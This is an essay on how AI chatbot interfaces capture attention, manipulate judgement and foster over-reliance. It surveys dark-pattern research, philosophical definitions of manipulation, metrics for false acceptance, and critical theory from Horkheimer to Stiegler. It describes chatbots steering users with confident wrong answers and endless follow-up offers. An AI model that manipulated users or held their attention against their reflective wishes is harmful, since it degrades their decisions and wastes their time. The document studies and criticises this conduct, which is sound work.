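# Attention capture and the manipulation of user judgement by AI interfaces

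## Attention capture, manipulation and over-reliance: definitions and measures

Attention capture means keeping people engaged with a product for longer, or more often, than they would choose on reflection. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Critics accused advertisers of manipulation long before the web existed, and critics of social media added the charge of attention capture. Critics now make both charges against AI systems, especially chatbots. Systems that answer questions also raise concerns about over-reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong.

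Suppose a traveller is packing the night before an early flight. At ten o'clock she asks a chatbot whether her power bank, a portable battery for charging a phone, can go in her checked suitcase, and she expects this to take two minutes. The chatbot says yes in a fluent, confident paragraph. The answer is wrong. Airlines make passengers carry power banks in the cabin because lithium batteries can catch fire. The reply ends with an offer to draw up a packing list, which she accepts. The list ends with an offer to suggest restaurants near her hotel, and the conversation then moves on to day trips. At ten to eleven she puts the phone down, annoyed at how late it is, and zips the power bank into the suitcase.

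This case involved both over-reliance and attention capture, and either could have happened without the other. If she had read the wrong answer, packed and gone straight to bed, that would have been over-reliance without attention capture. She would still have lost most of an hour that she wanted for sleep even if every answer had been right. The remedies differ too, since a more accurate model would save the battery but not the hour. The think tank Centre for Future Generations, in *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, links the two problems to different features of chatbots. Suggested follow-up questions make it easier to carry on, while a single fluent answer, unlike a page of search results, does little to prompt the user to compare sources. Whether anyone *manipulated* the traveller is a separate question about how the influence worked, and it is the hardest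 to settle.

### The attention economy

In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) traces to an essay on designing organisations. In the longer passage quoted in Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention* (2015), Simon explains that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. The more information there is, the scarcer attention becomes, and the more it matters how people divide it.

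Simon saw this as a problem for the recipient, who has too much to read. The phrase "attention economy" describes the same scarcity from the seller's side. A company that can gather attention can sell it, usually to advertisers, and users in effect exchange their time for a free service. Such a company earns more when people stay longer, whether or not they are glad they stayed, so it has a motive for attention capture. That motive doesn't show that any particular product captures attention, since a good novel also competes for people's time.

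### Designs that capture attention

The most careful definition of attention capture designs comes from a paper in human-computer interaction, *Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces*. Monge Roffarello, Lukoff and De Russis (2023) narrowed 1,334 database records to 43 papers. They built on the concept of a dark pattern, a design feature that leads users to act against their own interests or intentions, which the design practitioner Harry Brignull introduced in 2010. His twelve original patterns mostly concerned money and privacy, such as a shopping site slipping an extra item into the basket, and only one concerned attention.

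Monge Roffarello and colleagues define an attention-capture pattern as a recurring feature of interfaces that a designer uses to "exploit psychological vulnerabilities and capture attention". Often, they add, the user loses track of goals, of time and of control, and regrets it later. They list eleven patterns, of which three give the flavour:

- **Infinite Scroll.** New content loads at the bottom of the page for as long as the user keeps scrolling. The page never ends, so the user never reaches a natural place to stop.
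- **Neverending Autoplay.** The next video starts when the last one finishes, and the setting to prevent this is hard to find or missing. Continuing takes no decision, while stopping takes one.
- **Casino Pull-to-refresh.** The user drags the screen down to reload it and may or may not find something new. The name points to the slot machine. In the psychology of conditioning, rewards that arrive unpredictably reinforce a habit more strongly than rewards that arrive every time.

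Some of the eleven designs work by giving the user a false belief. A fake social notification, for instance, is a message from the platform made to look like one from another user. Others, such as pull-to-refresh, tempt the user with a short-term satisfaction without deceiving them. Monge Roffarello and colleagues call these designs seductive in their slides on the work. A definition of manipulation based on deception will exclude them.

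The definition has two problems. First, the same feature captures some people and serves others. Monge Roffarello and colleagues cite an earlier study of YouTube in which participants mostly described video recommendations as reducing their sense of control (77% of cases), but sometimes as supporting it (23%). Much depended on whether they had come for something in particular or just to pass the time. Second, the definition assumes a designer who uses the pattern to exploit a weakness, and outsiders can rarely establish that. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, drop this requirement and call a feature harmful if it causes harm, whatever its designers intended. Their definition seems better for chatbots, because the offer at the end of the traveller's answer may be a behaviour that the model picked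 up in training and no designer chose.

The 2023 review also includes only papers published up to June 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released, so its patterns come from social feeds, video sites and games. It does not settle whether the offer a chatbot makes at the end of a reply belongs on the list.

Companies record engagement, meaning measured use such as time spent, messages sent and return visits. Fifty minutes with a chatbot is engagement, but it is attention capture only if the user would, on reflection, have chosen to spend less time, which usage logs don't show. Researchers can ask people beforehand how long they intend to stay, or afterwards whether they regret the time. Both methods are imperfect, partly because people may change their plans for good reasons and be glad they stayed longer. Asking during a session is less reliable still, because users may be in what Monge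 Roffarello and colleagues describe as a state of absorption, in which self-awareness and deliberate choice fade and which people typically notice only once they are out of it.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between giving people reasons and forcing them, but they disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

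The best-known definition of manipulation in digital ethics is hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define it as intentionally and covertly steering someone's decision by exploiting a weak point in how that person decides. "Covertly" means that the target is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it by trying. This distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which are both open. The definition also separates manipulative nudges from other nudges, which are small changes to how choices appear that some economists recommend for people's own good. A nutrition label is not manipulative, but putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it works outside awareness and exploits a bias, though it may still be justified.

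Some manipulation seems completely open, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows two cases from other philosophers. A father who thinks New York is too dangerous repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels her trip out of guilt. An employee who wants a promotion keeps offering drinks to a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, and doesn't hide why. Susser and colleagues reply to such cases that open guilt-tripping is usually an attempt at manipulation that has failed to stay hidden. But it is odd to call the father's attempt a failure when it made his daughter cancel her trip. The reply also has an awkward consequence for policy. If manipulation must be hidden, a chatbot that announced "these suggestions are here to keep you talking" could no longer use them to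 manipulate a user who read and understood the notice, even if the suggestions still kept that user talking.

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle describes belief, desire and emotion as three "levers" that a manipulator can pull. People try to live up to ideals for each, and Noggle defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the account to attention, which falls short when too much of it goes to something of little relevance to the choice at hand. The influence does not have to be secret, so the father's guilt trip counts as manipulation if the guilt is excessive.

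Nagging and peer pressure fit less well, because a person can give in to them without any false belief or misplaced feeling. Noggle tries to include them in a later version of the account, from 2025, which defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake and counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake. If that is right, the account also covers seductive designs, whose users know they ought to stop. Whether pressure works this way is still disputed.

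Michael Klenk (2024) sets out the indifference view in *Rethinking Manipulation*: influence aimed at some goal is manipulation when the influencer does not choose the method in order to show the target reasons. On this view, a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they poll well is still manipulating them, since she would switch to bad arguments if those polled better.

### Manipulation without intentions

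The three accounts disagree most sharply about whether software can manipulate users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different layouts, notifications and kinds of content, and keeps whichever versions raise engagement. No person picks the winning version, but it may be one that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it deliberately.

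Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional, so a person or firm must be using the system as a tool. This definition fits a company that sets out to exploit its users' loneliness, but it fits poorly when a company told its software to raise engagement and never looked into how the software did so. That company intended to raise engagement, but it is hard to say that it intended the exploitation.

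Noggle's 1996 definition also requires someone to make an attempt. Other philosophers in the same tradition have versions without that condition, which count any influence that leaves a person short of the ideals. Such a version can apply to a machine, but it makes manipulation hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. The traveller would have ended up with the same false belief about her battery if a well-meaning friend had misremembered the rule, yet the friend would not have manipulated her.

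On Klenk's account, a system can manipulate because of its function, even if it has no intentions. YouTube's system for choosing the next video counts as manipulative because its function is to keep people watching, and that function explains what it selects, regardless of whether the viewer has any reason to watch. The account also correctly classes the mistaken friend as not manipulative, because he was trying to show the traveller a reason. Its weakness is that it covers too much, since songwriters do not choose a catchy chorus to reveal reasons either, and few people would call the chorus manipulation. Klenk concedes that the view risks classing far too many generative AI systems as manipulative and still needs a practical test. His first suggestion is to compare what the influencing party did with what it would have done if the goal had been to reveal reasons.

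Some philosophers take a middle position, that machines manipulate only in a looser sense or that their influence is merely manipulation-like. Another option is to trace the problem to designers who took too little care over how their system would treat people. The choice between these positions is partly about wording, but it changes what evidence an investigator needs. On the hidden-influence view, the investigator has to find out what the user could have noticed and what the company meant to do. On Noggle's view, the investigator has to check whether the user's beliefs, feelings and attention fitted the facts. On Klenk's view, the investigator has to examine what the designers or the training process selected for. A transcript of the conversation would be enough to answer the battery question, but by itself it would answer very little of the rest.

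### Google DeepMind's working definition

Laboratories that test their own models need a working definition of manipulation before philosophers agree on one. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, written for the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, King (2026) contrasts two chatbots that give health advice. One supplies facts, and the user makes a well-informed decision that improves their health. The other uses fear to push the user into an ill-informed decision that damages it. King calls the first beneficial, or rational, persuasion and the second harmful manipulation. The laboratory used this distinction in nine studies with more than 10,000 participants.

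The contrast pairs good means with good results and bad means with bad ones, but real cases can mix them. A chatbot might frighten a smoker into quitting with exaggerated statistics, or lead someone into harm with accurate ones. An earlier paper that Susser co-wrote, mostly with Google DeepMind researchers, handles such cases better. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines manipulative output by its process: output likely to change what people believe, prefer or do, by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade how they decide. These effects need only be likely; the machine doesn't have to intend them. Harm is a separate question, because rational persuasion can also cause it. For example, good arguments may convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal that contains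 an ingredient the child is allergic to.

El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client's body in the same session. An experiment that compares "rational" with "manipulative" chatbots is therefore comparing mixtures of the two, and its result depends on how well the researchers separated them.

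### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance is easier to pin down, provided that someone knows the right answers. Take an AI adviser that answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. The user accepts or rejects each answer, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Adviser wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

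The overall acceptance rate is 92%. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. *Discrimination* is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, here 95% (76/80) minus 80%, or 15 percentage points. A user who accepted every right answer and no wrong ones would score 100 points. A user who accepted every answer would score zero, and one who accepted answers at random by coin toss would score about zero.

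Fifteen points is not much. Suppose that all the questions are yes-or-no, so that rejecting an answer means choosing the opposite one. The user then gets 76 questions right by accepting good answers and 4 by rejecting bad ones, 80 in all. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would get the same score, because the user rejected as many good answers as bad ones, four of each.

It is tempting to skip all this and measure trust, either with a questionnaire or by counting how often people go along with the machine. The trouble is that the same 92% acceptance rate fits very different users:

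| Adviser right on | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False acceptance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80 of 100 | 80 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 40 points |
| 80 of 100 | 72 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | −10 points |
| 98 of 100 | 92 of 98 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 94 points |

The user in the bottom row accepts answers as often as the others but never accepts a wrong one, so the acceptance rate alone cannot show over-reliance. High trust in a very good adviser is warranted. A trust questionnaire is an even worse measure, because it records an attitude but neither the adviser's accuracy nor what the user did. Trust can be evidence of over-reliance only alongside a count of the wrong answers people accepted.

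The false acceptance rate can also mislead on its own. A user who rejects every answer has a rate of zero but learns nothing from the adviser. A warning label that makes people more suspicious of all answers will lower their false acceptance rate without making them better at spotting errors, and only the discrimination score will show this. A user who accepts every answer from an adviser that is right 98% of the time has a false acceptance rate of 100%, but will probably still do better than by working alone. How much the rate matters depends on how often the adviser is wrong, how well the user would do unaided, and how serious a mistake would be.

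Any experiment that uses these numbers faces two practical difficulties. The first is that a good adviser makes few errors, so the false acceptance rate is calculated from few cases. With 20 wrong answers, a single changed decision moves it by five percentage points. Experimenters can plant extra errors, but participants then have a worse adviser than the real one and may grow warier as they notice. The second difficulty is that people can accept an answer without being influenced by it. The traveller may have believed all along that power banks go in the suitcase, in which case the chatbot only failed to correct her. To distinguish influence from mere agreement, experimenters have to record what people think before they see the machine's answer.

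## What critical theorists claim about attention and the appearance of reason

The definitions so far apply to one person using one product, such as when a user stays longer than she wanted or accepts a wrong answer. Critical theorists make the much larger claim that modern industrial societies train people to give their attention to commercial products and to accept whatever looks rational, and that this training began long before computers. If they are right, the traveller who believed a chatbot about her power bank was doing what years of films, advertisements and official procedures had taught her to do, and was not simply careless.

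According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), critical theories are meant to criticise and change society, and they combine value judgements with evidence about how society works. The name mainly refers to the Frankfurt School, a loose group of German Marxist thinkers around the Institute for Social Research, which opened in Frankfurt in 1923. In 1937 Max Horkheimer, then the institute's director, explained how critical theory differs from ordinary social science. Traditional theorists take the existing social order as given and look for regularities in it, while critical theorists also ask whose purposes the order serves and want to help free people from domination.

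Marx had expected workers in advanced capitalist countries to revolt. German workers did not, and many of them turned to fascism when the economic crisis came. To explain why people support arrangements that seem to work against them, the Frankfurt theorists drew on Freud's psychology and on the sociologist Max Weber's account of how means-end calculation spread through modern bureaucracies. They also studied film, radio and advertising, which most Marxists had treated as a side issue. Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse did much of this work in the United States after fleeing the Nazis.

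### Reason as an instrument

"Instrumental reason" is the Frankfurt School's term for reason reduced to finding efficient means, with the ends left unexamined. Horkheimer (1947), in *Eclipse of Reason*, starts from what an ordinary person means by "reasonable", which is more or less "useful". He calls this subjective reason: the ability to calculate probabilities and so to fit the right means to a given end. Philosophers from Plato to the German idealists had also believed in objective reason, a rational order in the world itself, against which one could measure a person's aims as well as their methods. Horkheimer thinks that this belief has collapsed, and he draws a conclusion from the collapse:

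1. People have come to regard reason as nothing more than fitting means to ends.
2. Reason of this kind cannot judge an end, except by treating it as a means to something further.
3. People's ultimate aims must therefore come from elsewhere, such as taste, habit or the interests of powerful groups.
4. So reason will serve any aim whatever, and nobody can reject an aim on rational grounds.

He applies this to politics. If a powerful group would gain from a dictatorship and has a good chance of setting one up, then by the standard of subjective reason it would be foolish not to try. Those who stand to lose can complain, but they cannot show that the plan is unreasonable.

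A company whose software keeps whichever layouts raise engagement is reasoning well in this sense, though its procedure includes no step for asking whether people ought to stay. The example closely fits Horkheimer's description, although it is not his own.

In the same chapter, Horkheimer makes a less famous claim that is more directly relevant to AI. Once a thought becomes a tool, he writes, people can use it without actually thinking it. Mathematical symbols, for example, let someone carry out a long calculation without going through the reasoning behind each symbol. He grants that industry needs such shortcuts, but fears that they will become a general habit of mind and turn reason into something "accepted rather than intellectually experienced". Later worries about the appearance of reason start from this idea. People may agree with an answer because it has technical vocabulary, figures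 and orderly steps, even if they have not followed any of the steps.

The second premise is the weakest part of the argument, because people do reason about their ends. A man who works eighty hours a week for his family may notice that he never sees them and decide that he had wanted something else. People also ask whether their aims are compatible, and whether they would still want something if they knew more about it. Horkheimer's alternative is also hard to accept. Few readers now believe in a cosmic order that fixes human purposes, and he admits that the old concepts sound mythological today. His description of a reasoner who never examines the goal can still be accurate for some people and many organisations, even if it is wrong about reason in general.

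### The culture industry

In *The Culture Industry* (1944), a chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Adorno and Horkheimer treat Hollywood films, radio and magazines as a single industry. They chose the word "industry" to deny that popular culture comes from the people who consume it.

They argue, roughly, that a few companies make films and songs to a formula because it is the safe way to make money. In their account, the formula spares the audience any effort. Kant had thought that each mind must actively organise what the senses deliver, and the studio now does this for the customer. Anyone with a trained ear can guess the rest of a hit song from its first notes, and feels flattered to be right. A sound film moves so fast that a viewer who stops to think will lose track of the story. After enough films, people react automatically and come to want more of the same, which the industry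 then measures and supplies. A product's popularity therefore does not prove that it serves people's own wishes, because the industry helped to form those wishes.

That conclusion complicates the definition of attention capture, which relies on what people would choose on reflection. If the industry has shaped their reflection too, a user who says she is happy with her three hours may only be showing how well the industry trained her. Adorno and Horkheimer say that the public's approval of the system is part of the system and does not excuse it.

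They think people look for amusement because work has worn them out and they need something that takes no effort. They do not think audiences are simply fooled. According to the chapter's last sentence, consumers feel compelled to buy and use the products "even though they see through them". On this view a warning label would achieve little, since people already know what it would warn them about. The claim also fits the seductive designs in Monge Roffarello and colleagues' catalogue, which keep people scrolling without deceiving them.

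The evidence is thin, because Adorno and Horkheimer interpret films and songs, often brilliantly, but report no study of an audience. They think they can infer the effect on viewers from the product itself, without looking for a psychological mechanism. Yet some of their own examples suggest otherwise. They describe a housewife who uses the dark cinema as a refuge where she can sit unwatched for a few hours, and unemployed people who go there to keep cool in summer. These people use the film for purposes that no studio planned. Their friend Walter Benjamin was more hopeful about the same technology, and thought that mechanical reproduction might let ordinary people put art to political use.

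In the same chapter, Adorno and Horkheimer contrast the telephone, which lets each subscriber take an active part, with radio, which makes everyone a listener to the same programmes and gives them no way to reply. Much of their case rests on these two features of radio. A chatbot lets users reply and answers each one differently, so anyone extending the argument to chatbots has to show that a conversation can do what Adorno and Horkheimer thought only a broadcast did. Their argument leaves some room for this, because they also say that the culture industry sorts its customers into types and provides something for each "so that none may escape".

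### Marcuse on technological rationality

Marcuse brought these ideas to a much wider public in the 1960s. He preferred the term "technological rationality". In *The New Flesh*, Simpson and Sima (2025) explain this as the form instrumental reason takes under modern capitalism. Horkheimer and Adorno had traced instrumental reason to the earliest human attempts to master nature, but Marcuse tied it to twentieth-century industry, where efficiency and neutral objectivity appear to be goals in their own right.

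Marcuse (1964), in *One-Dimensional Man*, starts by accepting that the system works, a fact earlier Marxists had found awkward. It supplies cars, homes and television sets, and people really enjoy them. These goods bring habits and attitudes that tie people to the society that makes the goods. Because the system delivers so much so efficiently, its controls "appear to be the very embodiment of Reason", and anyone who objects looks neurotic. Marcuse concludes that people lose the ability to contrast the life they have with one they could have. He calls the result one-dimensional thought, in which people either dismiss ideas that go beyond the existing order or translate them into terms that fit it.

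An example from later in the book shows how the translation works. A factory worker complains that wages are too low. Researchers interview him, learn that his wife is in hospital and that he is worried about the bills, and restate his complaint as a fact about his own finances. The new version is more precise, and a manager can act on it, but it leaves out the worker's claim about wages in general. The same thing may happen when someone tells a chatbot that work has become unbearable and gets back a plan for managing stress.

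Marcuse calls a need false if social interests impose it on a person and it perpetuates toil, misery and injustice. He includes most of the wish to relax and have fun in the ways advertisements suggest. He says people must ultimately decide for themselves which needs are false, but only once they are free to give their own answer. He also denies that any tribunal has the right to decide for them, which leaves nobody who can decide now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have found the position paternalistic and possibly authoritarian, and have objected that Marcuse sees domination everywhere. The notion of attention capture is more modest, because it relies on what people say when they are rested and have had time to think.

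Marcuse expected the objection that he greatly overrated the power of the media. He replied that this misses the point, since people come to radio and television already conditioned by the rest of their lives. The reply is reasonable as sociology, but it means that an experiment that found television to have little influence on its viewers would no longer count against him.

### Can users change the design?

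Marcuse thought human action could alter technological rationality and the designs that come from it, as Domínguez Sánchez-Pinilla (2025) points out in *La teoría crítica de la tecnología y la emancipación posible*. If technology as a whole carried domination with it, better design would hardly be worth discussing. But as early as 1941, Marcuse wrote that technical devices can promote liberty as well as authoritarianism, and abundance as well as scarcity. Güzeldere (2026), in *Critical theory of artificial intelligence*, a master's thesis that applies Marcuse to AI, acknowledges that critics have called Marcuse technophobic and too pessimistic about change, though this charge is not quite fair.

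The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, a former student of Marcuse, made this the centre of his work. In his view, the interests of those in charge do shape technical designs, but usually several designs would work, and the choice between them is open to dispute. His best-known example is Minitel, a system of home terminals that the French telephone authority distributed in the 1980s so that households could look up information. Users took up a messaging function that the planners had hardly considered, and began using the system to talk to strangers.

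The example shows that users can change a system, but not that their changes will leave them more time. Many of the popular Minitel chat services were erotic, and they charged by the minute.

Designers have begun to dispute the look of chatbots in a similar spirit. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) observes that chat windows copy messaging apps, with turns, streaming text and blinking dots that make computation look like reflection. It proposes alternatives, including loading animations that would show users something about how the system produces its text. The paper offers these as a provocation to other designers and does not measure how the animations affect users' judgement. But the alternatives do show that the blinking dots are optional, which is Feenberg's point. If he is right, two interfaces to the same model could differ considerably in how long they hold people's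 attention and how readily people believe what they read, and researchers can test whether they do.

### Habermas's objection and his alternative

Jürgen Habermas, who worked with Horkheimer and Adorno in the 1950s and became the leading thinker of the next generation, argued that their critique of reason undermines itself. They write that "Enlightenment is totalitarian" in *The Concept of Enlightenment*, the opening chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. Habermas's essay *The Entwinement of Myth and Enlightenment* (1982) calls the book their blackest and most nihilistic, and objects that someone who argues that all reasoning serves domination is still reasoning and still asking readers to be persuaded. Philosophers call this a performative contradiction, because making the claim conflicts with its content. Horkheimer and Adorno needed at least one uncorrupted standard of reason to support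 their argument, and they never supplied it.

*Dialectic of Enlightenment* has defenders. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) takes seriously the book's stated aim of preparing a positive idea of enlightenment, free of its entanglement with domination. Freyenhagen complains in *Introduction* (2025) that the book's reputation as fundamentally contradictory has long overshadowed the book itself. Others read it as an attempt to make a familiar world look strange rather than to prove a theory. Pickford, in *Reason and Self-Reflection in Dialectic of Enlightenment* (2025), thinks that Habermas's charge of contradiction depends on one particular view of reasoning, but he also sees a problem with the rival reading. If the book only changes how things look to us, it is unclear how its results could become claims that are true or false.

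The narrower claim in *Eclipse of Reason*, that one kind of reasoning has crowded out another, is more useful for the study of AI. Horkheimer can make this claim without contradicting himself. It raises the questions of how much crowding out has happened and where, which rhetoric cannot settle.

Habermas keeps the critique of instrumental reason but denies that it applies to reason as a whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* says that reason looks like domination only to someone who mistakes technical control for the whole of communication. Habermas distinguishes strategic action from communicative action. In strategic action, each person aims at success and treats the others as factors to influence, whether by threats, bargains or tricks. In communicative action, people aim at understanding and coordinate what they do by reaching agreement. Communicative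 action has goals too, as when two people discuss how to move a piano, but each seeks the other's cooperation only through agreement.

On this theory, agreement is possible because a speaker who says something in earnest makes three claims at once and takes on a duty to defend them if challenged. If a friend had been in the room and told the traveller, "Take the power bank out of that suitcase," he would have been claiming that what he said was true (airlines forbid them in checked bags), that it was right for him to say it, and that he was sincere. She could have challenged each claim by asking whether that was really the rule, what business it was of his, or whether he was serious. If his answers satisfied her, she would have moved the power bank for reasons she had accepted.

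Manipulation, then, is strategic action that looks like communicative action. A salesman who poses as a friend relies on the customer taking his advice as sincere, and the trick would fail if people did not generally speak in earnest. Habermas concludes that strategic talk is parasitic on honest talk. He also argues that markets and bureaucracies coordinate people through money and power, without anyone having to agree on anything. He accepts this for trade and tax collection, but thinks it does damage when it spreads to upbringing, friendship or public debate, which depend on people understanding one another. He calls this spread the colonisation of the lifeworld. He made a related complaint about technocracy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes as reducing questions about the good life to technical problems.

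Chatbots fit these categories awkwardly. The offer of a packing list reads like a sincere wish to help. Concealed strategic action requires someone who conceals an aim, so the offer does not clearly qualify if no designer chose it. The colonisation argument fits better because it requires only a commercial incentive that reaches the user as a conversation. Sincerity is the hardest of the three claims to apply because it is unclear whether a language model has any inner states that its words could express. One later experiment on persuasion by AI builds directly on Habermas's distinction.

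Habermas's critics say that he idealises conversation. Nancy Fraser objected that the family, which he counts among the places where people reach understanding, is also a place where men have dominated women. Amy Allen has argued that power shapes communicative reason itself. A version of their point applies to AI, because although the traveller was free to ask the chatbot for its reasons, it would probably have given her reasons that sounded just as good as its answer.

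### Stiegler: from stored memory to lost skill

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who died in 2020, gave attention the central place that reason has in the older theories. His essay on the subject appeared in French in 2008 and in English as *The Epoch of Psychopower... Between Shame and Contempt* (2025). It is difficult to read, partly because it uses the vocabularies of several other philosophers.

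Stiegler's argument starts from the work of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who distinguished two kinds of memory. While you listen to a melody, you hold on to the notes that have just sounded, or you would hear only separate tones. Afterwards you can recall the whole melody, and this changes the next hearing because you now know what is coming. Stiegler adds a third kind, tertiary retention, which is memory stored in technical objects such as scores, diaries and films. In *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism* (*Radical Philosophy*, 2021), Manche notes that Stiegler's idea of technology stretches from flint tools to smartphones, since each is a material object that holds some human memory. Such objects let people inherit experiences they never had.

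Stiegler takes attention to be the interplay of memory and expectation, in which what people remember shapes what they expect. A trained musician, for example, anticipates a key change that an untrained listener does not notice. If stored memory shapes what people remember, and so what they expect, then attention isn't simply a natural power that each person has in a fixed amount. Parents, schools, books and instruments form it, through a process Stiegler calls education in the broadest sense.

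Stiegler argues that the objects that form attention can also ruin it. He describes them with the Greek word *pharmakon*, a drug that can be both remedy and poison. Plato had applied the word to writing, which preserves what people know but also gives them an excuse not to remember it. Jacques Derrida made the passage famous, and Stiegler extended the idea to technology in general. He therefore considers it a mistake to sort technologies into good and bad. The same screen can help a child learn to read or keep the child from finishing a page, depending on how people organise its use.

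Stiegler then asks who does the organising. He uses "psychopower" for the industrial capture and control of attention. His favourite example is a 2004 remark by Patrick Le Lay, the head of the French television channel TF1, that the channel sold Coca-Cola available human brain time. Stiegler argues that an industry that depends on capturing attention uses it up faster than anyone rebuilds it.

The last step is proletarianisation, which for Stiegler means losing knowledge or skill because a machine or technical system now holds it. Marx had described a machine that takes over the craft of the worker who tends it. Stiegler thinks that this loss of knowledge is what makes someone a proletarian, whatever their income. Manche sets out three stages, which add up over time:

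- Nineteenth-century industry took away know-how, such as a weaver's skill at the loom.
- Twentieth-century consumer society took away knowledge of how to live, including how to live with other people.
- Digital automation now takes away the capacity for theoretical thought. Stiegler's example was Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, whose expertise the financial algorithms would have made redundant.

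Putting knowledge into a machine does harm when people never learn it back from the machine. Storing knowledge in objects is not harmful in itself, as writing shows. Someone who can't cook might follow a recipe book for a year and learn to improvise a dinner from what is in the fridge. Someone who buys ready meals for a year also relies on knowledge that others have stored, but doesn't learn to cook.

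The evidence for all this is again weaker than the argument. Stiegler cites figures of more than six hours of captured attention a day in the United States, and eight and a half among young Americans. These figures measure engagement, not attention capture, and they don't show whether the hours damaged anyone's ability to concentrate. He also argues that attention deficit disorder has overwhelmingly social causes, and he dismisses neurological accounts of it as contemptuous of those who suffer from it. Twin studies link much of the variation in the disorder to genetic differences, which is hard to reconcile with his view, though it would not rule out a social cause for a rise in cases.

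### Is technology or profit to blame?

Manche criticises Stiegler from the left. She argues that he treats technology as the driver of history and plays down the profit motive. He dates the start of the industrial revolution to the meeting between James Watt, who had improved the steam engine, and the businessman Matthew Boulton. Manche replies that steam did not replace water power on technical merit alone, because the availability of cheap labour was decisive. She makes the same complaint about his politics. Stiegler proposed a "contributive income" for activities that add to society's knowledge, partly because he expected automation to destroy vast numbers of jobs, and Manche finds that forecast economically unjustified. She also reports John Hutnyk's doubt that proletarianisation can be everyone's condition, rich or poor.

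She has a point about the history, and it matters for chatbots. If the technique itself does the damage, a public library's chatbot would wear down its users' skills as surely as a commercial one. It should be much less harmful if the cause is profit, and reformers should then focus on business models. Stiegler could answer that the concept of the pharmakon allows for both causes. He explicitly refused to reject industrial society, calling such rejection futile and irresponsible, and he wanted public policy to turn the same techniques towards education. But he says little about why a company would cooperate.

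Shoshana Zuboff, formerly of Harvard Business School, puts the profit motive first. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argues that internet companies record far more about their users than they need to run their services, use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to other businesses. In her view, steering behaviour is the surest way to predict it, so these companies have a reason to steer their users. Attention matters in this account mainly because people who stay longer leave more data. She assumes that the predictions work well, but the companies that sell them have a strong incentive to exaggerate their accuracy. Her argument also fits an advertising business better than a chatbot whose users pay a monthly fee.

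### Applying the theories to language models

None of the older theorists wrote about chatbots. Horkheimer and Adorno wrote in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* that thought was imitating the machine "so that it can finally be replaced by the machine". In context, the line is about people who have begun to think mechanically, though it now reads like a prophecy. Marcuse came closer. Simpson and Sima quote a 1965 passage in which he calls computers a triumph of capitalism's formal rationality because they calculate everything "no matter what the purpose". He was thinking of computers that calculate profits and the odds of nuclear annihilation, not ones that chat. Stiegler wrote a good deal about algorithms, but he died more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

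Recent authors' additions are therefore their own and have to be judged separately. Nony (2024), in *Proletarianization of the Mind*, applies Stiegler to AI. Her concern is that AI, as a network of automated systems, speeds up losses that earlier media had begun, not that ChatGPT can write a poem. Her most original step is to divide Stiegler's stored memory into two kinds. When you write a note, you record something you know, and a reader can take it up again. When an app records how you use it, a machine stores data for another machine to analyse, often before you have noticed that there was anything to record. She calls this preemption and thinks it narrows the range of thought by feeding people's past patterns back to them.

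The distinction is useful, but Nony's argument suits a recommendation feed better than a chatbot. A feed can draw on behaviour that the user never meant as a message, whereas a chatbot works mostly from what the user types, and the user can read and dispute its replies. Nony derives her conclusions from theory and doesn't compare people who use these systems with people who don't. The French philosopher Anne Alombert, who worked with Stiegler, makes an argument closer to everyday use. She argues that people stop practising expression when they let a model put their thoughts into words, and that a system that computes likely continuations will favour what is already common.

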